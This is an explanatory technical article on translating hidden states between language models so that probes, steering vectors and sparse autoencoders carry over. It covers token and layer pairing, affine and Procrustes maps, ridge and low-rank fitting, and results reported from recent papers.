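# Translating hidden states between language models: affine maps, stitching, shared dictionaries and crosscoders

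## What a hidden state is and why two models' hidden states do not match

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. After each layer, every token in the text has its own long vector of numbers, called its hidden state or activation. Interpretability researchers study these vectors to learn what a model is representing, and edit them to change what it does. But each of their tools works only in the model whose hidden states were used to build it. Translating hidden states between models is an attempt to get around this limitation. A researcher takes the vector that one model (the source) computes for some text, uses it to estimate the vector that another model (the target) computes for the same text, and then uses this mapping to transfer a tool, or sometimes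 the computation itself, between the models.

### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding. In each layer, an attention block then brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another by writing to it and reading from it. Its width is fixed within a model, ranging from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns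 the sum into scores for the possible next tokens.

A hidden state, written $h$, is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrix multiplications, apart from a normalization step that rescales the vector before it is read. Each output of a matrix that reads the stream is a weighted combination of all the coordinates, which corresponds to a direction in the space, so no single coordinate has a special role.

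### Concepts as directions, and three tools that use them

The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. The best-known example is from older word embeddings, where the vector from "queen" to "king" roughly matches the vector from "woman" to "man". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list concepts that researchers have since found as directions in language models, including sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and the latitude and longitude of places. They also list exceptions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models represent numbers on a spiral when adding. Sometimes the result depends on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello, directions for "black stone" and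 "white stone" gave only 62–75% accuracy, while directions for "my stone" and "your stone" gave 99%.

A *probe* is the simplest tool that exploits this. It is a direction $w$, and its score for a hidden state is the dot product

$$w \cdot h,$$

which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. A score above some threshold counts as "concept present". A *steering vector* $v$ does the opposite job. It changes the hidden state, to

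$$h + a\,v,$$

where the number $a$ sets the strength, and the model then carries on from the altered state. The usual recipe for $v$ is to average the hidden states of texts that have the concept, average those of texts that lack it, and subtract. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scale the push by the length of $h$ itself, so that a strength of 0.1 means a tenth of the hidden state's own length. They also found that the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment is generally not the one that best changes it, since detection gains from allowing for how widely the hidden states spread within each class and steering mostly does not.

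Probes and steering vectors both need someone to pick the concept beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few features at a time. In its common TopK form it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

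The encoder computes one score per dictionary entry. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that entry's vector and sums the results into $\hat h$, the reconstruction, which training pushes towards $h$. Each entry, or feature, therefore has two directions, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that detects it much as a probe would and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that writes it back much as a steering vector would. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses by default a dictionary four times as wide as the hidden state, $k = 64$, and five million hidden states for training. For a model of width 4,096, that makes 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active on any one token.

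Earlier SAEs kept every positive score and added a penalty on their total, whose weight needed tuning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that TopK gives better reconstructions for the same number of active features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, from the texts that activate it and from what happens when they turn it up. For example, when researchers increased a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

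### Why a copied tool fails

The most basic obstacle to using one model's sentiment probe on another is that their hidden states may have different lengths. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, while a model that Anthropic used for experiments in 2023 had hidden states of 1,280. A probe takes a dot product with the hidden state, which is undefined for vectors of different lengths.

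The probe would still fail if the two models had equal width, as a toy case shows. Suppose model A's hidden states have just two numbers, the first for how positive a text is and the second for how formal. A warm, slightly formal thank-you note gets $(3, 1)$, and a rude text message gets $(-2, -2)$. Build model B by rotating every hidden state of A 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match. B makes exactly the same predictions as A, and the distance between the two texts is the same in both models. But in B the note is at $(-1, 3)$ and the rude message is at $(2, -2)$.

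A's sentiment probe is $w = (1, 0)$. In A it correctly scores the note 3 and the message −2. Copied into B, it measures informality instead and scores the note −1 and the message 2, so the rude message ranks as the more positive of the two. The copied steering vector fails in the same way. Adding $(2, 0)$ makes the note warmer in A, but in B it makes the note casual without changing its warmth. B still represents sentiment, and the probe that measures it there is $(0, 1)$, which is A's probe after the same quarter turn.

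Real transformers have this freedom too. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that all the hidden states of a transformer can be rotated without changing its output if its weights are adjusted to compensate. The proof covers models that normalize a vector by dividing it by its length, which rotation preserves, and models with the older kind of normalization can be converted to that form. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that the same trick can embed a model in a wider stream without changing its function, so hidden states of different widths can have the same content. In the toy case the copied direction landed on another concept, but in thousands of dimensions it usually doesn't. After a random rotation, its typical overlap with the right direction is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width, or 1/64 for a model of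 width 4,096, so the copied probe is close to a random one.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied the rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters. This changed the loss less than retraining with a different random seed does. But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates held extreme values, which would not happen if the axes were arbitrary. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. The axes of a trained model are therefore not quite arbitrary, but this is little help with copying, because coordinate 17 of one model still need not correspond to coordinate 17 of another.

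Rotation is the mildest version of the problem. Models also differ in scale, sometimes enormously. Sadeghi and Becker measured the per-dimension variance of hidden states among texts of the same class. It was about 0.01 in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 to 7,000 in Google's Gemma-3-12B-it, so the standard deviations differ by a factor of roughly 600 to 800. Adding a vector of ordinary size for Gemma would overwhelm a LLaMA hidden state, while one sized for LLaMA would have almost no effect in Gemma.

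When two models differ in scale, steering vectors and probes have to be converted differently. Suppose model B's hidden states match A's except that B records sentiment at ten times the size, so the thank-you note becomes $(30, 1)$. A steering vector along sentiment must then be ten times as long to have the same effect, while a sentiment probe must be a tenth as long to give the same score. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the general rule that when an invertible matrix $A$ takes $h$ to $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed, times $w$). It is easy to treat the two alike because both are stored as lists of $d$ numbers, and the two rules do agree when the matrix is a pure rotation. In an SAE, the encoder rows follow the rule for probes and the decoder columns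 follow the rule for steering vectors.

Differences in tokenizers and layer counts also make it harder to choose which hidden states to compare. Models with different tokenizers split the same sentence into different pieces, so a token in one model may have no counterpart in the other. When models have different numbers of layers, the same layer number falls at a different relative depth in each. Sadeghi and Becker compare layer 14 of LLaMA's 32 with layer 21 of Gemma's 48. Both are about 44% of the way up, whereas LLaMA's layer 21 is about two thirds of the way up.

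### What transfer is for

The most obvious reason to translate hidden states is to save computation. SAEs take a lot of computation to train, and each model needs one for every layer of interest. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred an SAE from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model of the same family and used it as the starting point for training. The new SAE reached about 90% explained variance (the share of the variation in the true hidden states that the reconstruction reproduces) with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch. Both models are tiny, and the saving would matter more if it held for models large enough that training an SAE takes substantial computation.

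Another reason to translate hidden states is that developers have to rebuild or rediscover their probes, SAEs and other activation tools for each new language model, as Kim, Mun and Han (2026) point out in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. A team that monitors deployed models with probes for toxicity or refusal loses coverage at every upgrade until it has collected data and refitted the probes. A working translation would let the team use its old probes from the first day, if they stay accurate enough. Researchers also want to know how models differ, such as what fine-tuning changed or which concepts a larger model has that a smaller one lacks. This requires a common vocabulary for both models, which crosscoders (sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once) are meant to provide.

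All of this depends on an assumption about how much models have in common, which researchers discuss as universality. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms. Strong universality is the claim that the same features, and the same circuits connecting them, arise in all models with similar training. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie what models learn, but that each model implements them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

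### Similar, predictable, usable

The claim that two models "represent things the same way" can have at least three meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

It can mean that the two spaces have a similar shape, so texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. A researcher can check this without building any translation. In the quarter-turn example the shapes are identical, but the copied probe still fails. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this kind of agreement "similarity" and reserve "alignment" for the stricter case of shared coordinates, where a probe fitted on one set of hidden states works on the other without refitting. (This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to whether an AI system has the aims people intended.) They draw the distinction between two languages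 inside one model, but it applies unchanged to two models.

Matching can also mean that one model's hidden states are predictable from the other's. To test this, a researcher fits a function on texts that both models have processed, then checks its predictions on new texts. The function is most often an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. The predictions are exact for the rotated model but only approximate for independently trained models. The remaining error may be harmless, or it may include the information that a particular tool uses.

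On the most demanding reading, the target model must be able to continue computing from the estimate as it would from its own hidden state. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, show that an estimate can be accurate by the usual measures and still fail this test. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two small open models with the same tokenizer. After they normalized the hidden states to unit length, the cosine similarity between estimate and truth was about 0.97, and the estimates explained 88% of the variance. They then tested the larger model on 396 questions that require combining several facts. With its own hidden states, it produced an answer containing the right one for 35 questions. With translated states, it did so for one on average, and for three after they corrected the length of the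 vectors. The score stayed at 35 when they passed the model's own hidden states through the same code, so the code did not cause the drop.

Adding a small amount of the translated state, instead of fully replacing the original, made no detectable difference. This is hard to interpret because a text message from the smaller model did not help either (33 questions), and a test where text doesn't help is poorly suited to detecting a benefit from hidden states. The collapse under full replacement is more informative, though it comes from one pair of small models at one depth.

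## Matching the text positions and layers of two models

Fitting a translation map requires pairs of hidden states, one from each model, that belong to the same piece of text. Running both models on the same document is easy, but matching their tokens and layers takes more care. A mistake in the matching can make two similar models appear to have little in common.

### Pairing tokens

When two models use the same tokenizer, their text positions already match, since the 17th token of a text is the same in each. Chen and colleagues used only such pairs, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They collected hidden states at every token in 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, except at special tokens, which mark formatting.

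Models from different families usually split text differently. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The unbelievable result." Qwen3 splits it into four tokens (The / unbelievable / result / .) and Ministral-3 splits it into six (The / unbel / iev / able / result / .). Qwen3's tokens end after characters 3, 16, 23 and 24, including spaces, and Ministral-3's end after characters 3, 9, 12, 16, 23 and 24.

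Pairing tokens by position number mismatches them from the second token onward. Yun and colleagues measured the effect on key-value caches, which store vectors that attention computes from the hidden states and have the same pairing problem. They used a regression to translate caches from Ministral-3-14B to Llama-3.1-8B, then tested Llama on the multiple-choice science questions of the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Llama got 26% right when they paired tokens by number, about what guessing would give on four options, and 88% when they paired them by character position. The same change did not help a different map (31% before, 29% after), so good pairs are necessary but do not make up for a poor map.

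Character-offset matching comes in two versions. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, match each target token to the first source token that ends at the same character or later. If target token $i$ ends at character $e_i$ and source token $k$ ends at $s_k$, the partner is

$$j(i) = \arg\min_k \{\, s_k : s_k \ge e_i \,\}.$$

When Qwen3 is the source, Ministral-3's "unbel" then gets the Qwen3 state for the whole word, which includes letters that Ministral-3 has not yet processed. Yun and colleagues instead use the state at the most recent token boundary that both models share, so "unbel" gets the state for "The". That state never includes text the target model has not yet processed, but it has no information about the new word. Neither problem arises in the opposite direction, because every Qwen3 boundary in this phrase is also a Ministral-3 boundary.

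Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, match windows of tokens that decode to the same text. Their algorithm moves through both token sequences from the left, comparing the decoded text. "The" matches at once. Where Qwen3 has the single token "unbelievable" and Ministral-3 starts with "unbel", the algorithm extends the shorter side to "unbeliev" and then to "unbelievable", which matches. They keep only the hidden state at the last token of each window, here Qwen3's "unbelievable" and Ministral-3's "able", hoping it captures the whole window. Of 1,000 texts, the algorithm aligned 992 for Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Curly quotation marks and emoji caused many of the failures. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the method to any number of models by repeatedly extending the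 window with the least text until all windows decode to the same string.

Kim and colleagues first choose the cut points, keeping only prefixes of a document that end on a token boundary in every source model. They then pair the states at the final token of each prefix. In the example, these prefixes end at characters 3, 16, 23 and 24, which gives the same pairs as the windows. If a stretch of text can't be matched, the window algorithm stops there and drops the rest of the document, whereas a search for shared boundaries can continue past it. When another model was added, at least 99.83% of the cut points chosen for the source models were also token boundaries in the new model.

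The table shows which Qwen3 token each rule assigns to each Ministral-3 token.

| Ministral-3 token | Ends at | Same position number | Next source boundary | Last shared boundary | Windows or shared prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | The | The | The | The |
| unbel | 9 | unbelievable | unbelievable | The | dropped |
| iev | 12 | result | unbelievable | The | dropped |
| able | 16 | . | unbelievable | unbelievable | unbelievable |
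| result | 23 | none | result | result | result |
| . | 24 | none | . | . | . |

Good pairing does not make tokenizers irrelevant. Gorbett and Jana found that transfer still works better between models whose tokenizers overlap more.

### Pairing layers

Layers have no equivalent of a character count, so researchers have to pair them by a rule of thumb or by measurement. The commonest rule is equal relative depth. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, use it to move small trained add-ons from a donor model to a recipient. Donor layer $l_D$ goes with recipient layer

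$$l_R = \left\lfloor l_D \cdot \frac{L_R}{L_D} \right\rfloor,$$

where $L_D$ and $L_R$ are the two models' layer counts and the brackets mean rounding down. Layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, therefore goes with layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. An alternative is to count back from the output, last layer with last layer. Llama's layer 8 then goes with Qwen's layer 20, and Qwen's first 12 layers have no partner at all. Counting back only covers every target layer if the source is at least as deep as the target.

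Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA score. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) discards the directions in which each set of hidden states barely varies, projects both sets onto a shared subspace where they correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. They used it because it takes little compute and is closely tied to how well a linear map could relate the two layers. It paired layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 4 of Pythia-160M, layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. Matching by relative depth would have given layers 6, 12 and 32, which is close to the SVCCA choice for Gemma but further from it for the smaller models.

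Another measure, CKA (centered kernel alignment), makes a table for each model of how similar its states are for every pair of texts, then takes the cosine similarity between the two tables. It may be the safer choice for matching layers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) cites a comparison of networks that differed only in their starting weights, so layer 5 of one should match layer 5 of another. CKA identified the corresponding layers, but SVCCA did not.

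All of these methods match each layer to a single layer in the other model. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, allow a layer to be matched to several. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another with the smallest total penalty. For each pair of layers, their method first matches individual neurons by how similarly they respond to the same texts, and the remaining mismatch becomes the penalty for pairing those layers. It then finds the plan with the smallest total penalty in which every source layer's weight is fully distributed and every target layer receives an equal share. If the two models have the same number of layers, the best plan is one-to-one. Otherwise, layers have to be split. On Llama and Qwen models, early layers matched early layers and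 late layers matched late layers, although the method doesn't impose an order.

It is less clear how much the layer plan contributed. For Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, the correlation between reconstructed and true activations was 0.558 with the optimal plan and 0.510 after Shah and Khosla shuffled the layers at random. In the other five model pairs, shuffling lowered the correlation by between 0.009 and 0.022. They averaged activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which avoids the problem of matching tokens between models but obscures variation within a text.

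### MATCHA: learning the layer pairs

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATCHA, a network trained to work out how the two models' layers correspond for each prompt. MATCHA takes the source model's hidden states at the prompt's final token, stacked with one row per layer ($X^s$), and estimates the corresponding stack for the target model.

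The design borrows the attention mechanism from transformers. Each target layer has a query, a vector that MATCHA learns in training and then keeps fixed, because the target's own states are not available when the map is in use. Each source layer has a key, which MATCHA computes from that layer's hidden state with a learned matrix, $K = X^s W^K$. The match between queries and keys gives the layer matrix

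$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of a query and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. For Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B, $\alpha$ has 32 rows and 16 columns, and row 20 holds the recipe for target layer 20 as a blend of the source's layers. The keys depend on the prompt, so the recipe can too.

Multiplying $\alpha$ by $X^s$ produces the blends, which still have the source's width. A feature map then carries them into the target's space. It consists of one matrix $W$ and a small two-layer network FF that adds a correction:

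$$Z = \alpha X^s W, \qquad \hat X^t = Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z).$$

All the target layers share this feature map, so the estimates for layers 20 and 21 differ only in the blend and in a rescaling to each layer's typical size. Training minimizes the squared error between $\hat X^t$ and the true states.

Sudakov and colleagues trained on LIMA, a small, varied set of instructions with 1,030 training conversations and 300 test prompts. They used seven instruction-tuned models (Llama at 1B, 3B and 8B, Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and Gemma-2-2B), giving 42 ordered pairs. Their main test is retrieval, measured as the share of test prompts for which the target's true state is the nearest neighbour of the estimate. They label their groups by model size but sort them by layer count, so Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, counts as "bigger" than Qwen2.5-7B, with 28.

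| Method | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 83.3% | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| Relative depth, MATCHA's feature map | 72.7% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
| Counting back, MATCHA's feature map | 71.6% | 75.9% | not applicable |
| CKA weights, MATCHA's feature map | 54.4% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Command-V | 54.1% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| Optimal transport | 3.0% | 4.1% | 3.7% |

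When two models have the same number of layers, relative depth and counting back are the same rule, so the gap between 72.7% and 71.6% roughly shows how much these scores vary for reasons unrelated to layers. MATCHA's lead of 9 to 12 points is far larger. But MATCHA led the runner-up by only 0.005 to 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a measure that compares the next-token predictions the states lead to, so much of its retrieval gain may have little effect on the target model's output.

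The fairest comparison is between MATCHA and relative depth, because they differ only in the layer matrix. It is still a little unfair to relative depth when the target model is deeper than the source. Relative depth then assigns the same source layer to two or more target layers, and because those target layers share a feature map, their estimates are the same apart from the rescaling. This may be part of why MATCHA's lead is largest when the target is deeper.

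The other baselines have disadvantages largely unrelated to how they pair layers. Command-V fits a separate least-squares map for each layer pair, and even the narrowest of the seven models has hidden states of 1,536 numbers, so there are fewer training prompts than coefficients to estimate for each output. The CKA baseline applies a softmax to scores between 0 and 1. A plain softmax of such scores can't give any layer more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the baseline probably blends far too many layers, and its result doesn't show how well picking the single layer with the highest CKA would work. Optimal transport matches individual neurons, which works poorly if the two models' coordinates differ by something like a rotation.

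The learned matrices roughly follow relative depth, but each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When Sudakov and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted source layer for each target layer, retrieval became substantially worse, and no cut-off did as well as the full matrix. This test exaggerates the case for bands, since the feature map had learned to work with blends of layers. The relative-depth baseline is better evidence, because it was trained on single layers from the start and still did clearly worse. Yun and colleagues also predicted the receiving model's cache better from three source layers spaced four apart than from one. However, neighbouring states in a running sum are similar, and averaging them may simply reduce noise, so these results don't show that a target layer's content is spread over several source layers.

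MATCHA was also used to transfer a probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions. The transferred probe had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when layers were matched by relative depth (0.5 is chance). In tests of steering refusal behaviour, MATCHA had the best average in the main comparison, but in some per-pair results a plain neural network with no layer matrix was the best method for more pairs than MATCHA was.

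### Which tokens and which text to fit on

MATCHA and Command-V both learn from only the final token of each prompt. This makes token matching unnecessary, because at that point both models have processed the whole prompt, however they split it into tokens. But the resulting sample is small and narrow. A thousand prompts yield a thousand pairs per layer, compared with 1.42 million for Kim and colleagues and 100 million for Jiralerspong and Bricken. And since MATCHA's prompts are in chat format, the final token is typically a formatting marker just before the model's answer. A map trained only on such states has not been trained on states from the middle of a sentence. That is acceptable for Command-V, whose add-ons act only on the final tokens of a prompt, but not for a monitoring probe that scores every token, or for a sparse autoencoder.

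Matching by windows or shared prefixes takes pairs from throughout a text but drops tokens like "unbel", so the map is later applied to tokens it was not trained on. Some positions are better left out, however. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded from each training batch any hidden state whose norm was more than twice the median, because Qwen's could reach ten times the median, especially at the first token of a text. Otherwise, a few unusually large vectors would heavily influence a squared-error fit.

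The choice of text matters for the same reason as the choice of tokens. Chen and colleagues fitted their map on web pages with the special tokens masked, so the data did not include the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Refusal probes often read hidden states at those markers. Jiralerspong and Bricken used half web text and half chat logs. Chat was also harder to align in their Llama and Qwen test, where it accounted for seven of the eight failures, though eight is a small number to generalize from.

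Kim and colleagues' results suggest how much matching worsens on text unlike the fitting data. They fitted their shared space on 85% web text, with some instructions, mathematics and code. On held-out text from the same mixture, it retrieved the matching state out of 3,600 almost every time. On 3,600 texts about nine behaviours and topics, such as refusal, toxicity and science, it did so only 61–79% of the time. Some of this drop occurred because each topic contains many near-identical texts, which makes the test harder. The right text was among the ten nearest in 80–91% of cases. The figures don't separate this effect from that of unfamiliar text.

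## Fitting an affine map between two models

Once each source hidden state has a partner in the target model, the next step is to find a matrix and an offset that turn one into the other. If model A's hidden states have $d_A$ numbers and model B's have $d_B$, the problem is to choose a matrix $M$, with $d_B$ rows and $d_A$ columns, and an offset $b$ so that

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

on new text. The main solutions differ in how far they let $M$ stretch and skew the source space. The less freedom $M$ has, the more a good fit reveals about the two models.

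### Least squares and ridge regression

Least squares picks the $M$ and $b$ with the smallest total squared error over the training pairs. The best offset always sends the average source state to the average target state, so a researcher can subtract both averages first and solve for $M$ alone. With the centred source states as the rows of $X$ and their centred partners as the rows of $Y$, the solution is

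$$M = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $M$ is a separate regression that predicts one target coordinate from all the source coordinates. The only assumption is that each target coordinate is roughly a weighted sum of the source coordinates. Such a map keeps straight lines straight but can change lengths and angles.

Between two models of width 4,096, $M$ has 16.8 million entries, and the solution isn't unique until there are more than 4,096 training pairs. Even then, source directions that barely vary cause trouble, because inverting $X^\top X$ divides by their tiny variation and magnifies any noise in them. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$, which gives

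$$M = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient along each principal direction of the source states by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the total squared variation along that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $s = 99$ keeps 99% of its coefficient and one with $s = 1$ keeps half. Shrinking low-variation directions the most helps guard against noise, but it also weakens the translation of any concept that the source model represents with little variation.

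The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the source hidden states. Gemma's hidden states have several hundred thousand times the variance of LLaMA's, so a penalty suited to Gemma would shrink a map from LLaMA to almost nothing. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), which fits maps between languages instead of models, sets $\lambda$ to 1% of the average eigenvalue of the source data's $X^\top X$. Sadeghi and Becker choose $\lambda$ by the error on held-out sentences.

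### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes allows $M$ only to rotate or reflect the space. It starts from the singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

$$Y^\top X = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad M = U V^\top.$$

The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch $\Sigma$. When model B's hidden states are model A's rotated by a quarter turn, $Y^\top X$ is that quarter turn multiplied by a symmetric stretch, so removing the stretch recovers the turn exactly.

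A Procrustes map between models of equal width preserves every length and angle. Its transpose is its inverse, so one matrix works in both directions. But it relies on a much stronger assumption than a least-squares map does. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that a rotation and an overall rescaling can match two centred sets of vectors exactly only if their tables of pairwise dot products agree up to scale. Least squares can fit 4,000 pairs perfectly at width 4,096 even if the paired vectors are unrelated, which a rotation can't do.

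Sadeghi and Becker apply the same formula to models of different widths. Mapping into a wider model places the source space inside the target space without distortion, but if the target is narrower, the map has to discard some source directions before rotating the rest.

Murphy and Brostow compared rotations, which cannot stretch the space, with maps fitted by ridge regression, which can, on 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. Instead of hidden states, they mostly used one vector per word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 others. They then steered the target model with each transferred vector and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words shifted. In late layers, the rank correlation between these shifts and those produced by the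 target's own vectors was 0.72 for rotations and 0.78 for ridge. With maps fitted on each word's average hidden state, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.89, so in both cases the correlation for rotations was about nine tenths of that for ridge.

### Centring, scaling and whitening

Centring matters most for Procrustes. Hidden states often lie far from zero in a common direction, so a rotation fitted on raw states would mostly line up the two averages. Least squares with an offset needs no separate centring, because fitting the offset has the same effect.

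The offset $b$ applies to hidden states but not to differences between them. If a steering vector moves the source state by $v$, the estimate moves by $Mv$, because $b$ cancels. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) nevertheless adds the offset to the steering vectors it maps from small models to larger ones, which shifts every steered state by a constant unrelated to the concept.

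Rescaling the source coordinates doesn't change least-squares predictions, because $M$ compensates. It does change ridge predictions, because a coordinate with smaller values needs a larger coefficient, which increases the penalty. A Procrustes map can't rescale vectors, so the researcher has to match their overall size separately. Murphy and Brostow set the length of each transferred vector from the typical size of the target's own hidden states.

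Whitening goes further, transforming each model's states so that all directions have equal variance and no two correlate. If $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two models' covariance matrices, a whitened rotation is

$$M = C_B^{1/2}\, R\, C_A^{-1/2},$$

which removes A's pattern of spread, applies a rotation $R$, and then puts in B's pattern. Full whitening has the same weakness as unpenalized least squares, because it magnifies source directions that contain mostly noise. Murphy and Brostow therefore whiten only partly, to a degree they choose on held-out words. This raised the late-layer score from 0.72 to 0.77, almost level with ridge. Most of ridge's advantage over a plain rotation therefore came from correcting how widely each model spreads its vectors along different directions.

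### Low-rank maps

A low-rank map passes the hidden state through only $k$ dimensions, so it has far fewer coefficients to estimate. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) centre both sets of states, project each onto its top $k$ principal components, fit a ridge regression from the source's components to the target's, and expand the result to the target's full width. They chose $k = 256$ by validation error for three pairs of models, including Llama-3.1-8B and 70B. The regression between components then has 65,536 coefficients, compared with 33.6 million for a full matrix between the two Llamas.

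This recipe assumes that the directions with the most variance are the ones worth keeping. Reduced-rank regression instead fits the full map first, then keeps the $k$ directions that account for most of its predictions, so it drops directions that vary widely but that the source can't predict. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026), which predicts brain recordings from a language model's hidden states, directions chosen by reduced-rank regression on one dataset worked better on another than principal components did, for every pair of datasets.

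### Training an upward and a downward map together

Many uses need a map in each direction, but two separately fitted regressions are not inverses of each other. If a quantity in model A has a correlation of 0.8 with its counterpart in model B, and both are measured in standard deviations, the regression in either direction multiplies by 0.8, so mapping there and back multiplies by 0.64. Sadeghi and Becker accept this and fit each direction separately, as does *VERS* (2026) for maps between small and large Qwen3 models.

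Chen and colleagues train the two maps together. For a smaller model A and a larger model B, $T_\uparrow(h_A) = M_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow$ maps up and $T_\downarrow(h_B) = M_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow$ maps down. For each token they minimize

$$\begin{aligned}
L = {}& \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A\big) \\
&+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B\big),
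\end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The terms on the top line reward accurate translation, and those below it penalize any change after a round trip. Because the round-trip terms involve products of the two matrices, there is no simple closed form, and Chen and colleagues use gradient descent for two passes over the data. They compared several values of $\alpha$ by how well each model predicted text from translated states and settled on 1. They could have trained on text prediction directly, but every training step would then have had to run through the later layers of both models.

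### Why the larger space cannot be fully recovered

The penalty on the trip from B to A and back generally can't reach zero, because the smaller model has too few dimensions. GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium's have 1,024, so every output of an affine map from small to medium lies in an affine subspace of at most 768 dimensions. Medium therefore has at least 256 independent directions in which the estimate is the same for every text, and a probe along any of them gives a constant score. More training data can't change this, because it follows from the shape of $M$.

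Mapping hidden states into the other model and back harms the larger model more than the smaller one. In Chen and colleagues' three model pairs, this round trip raised the smaller model's next-token loss by less than 1% and the larger model's by 1.4% to 13%.

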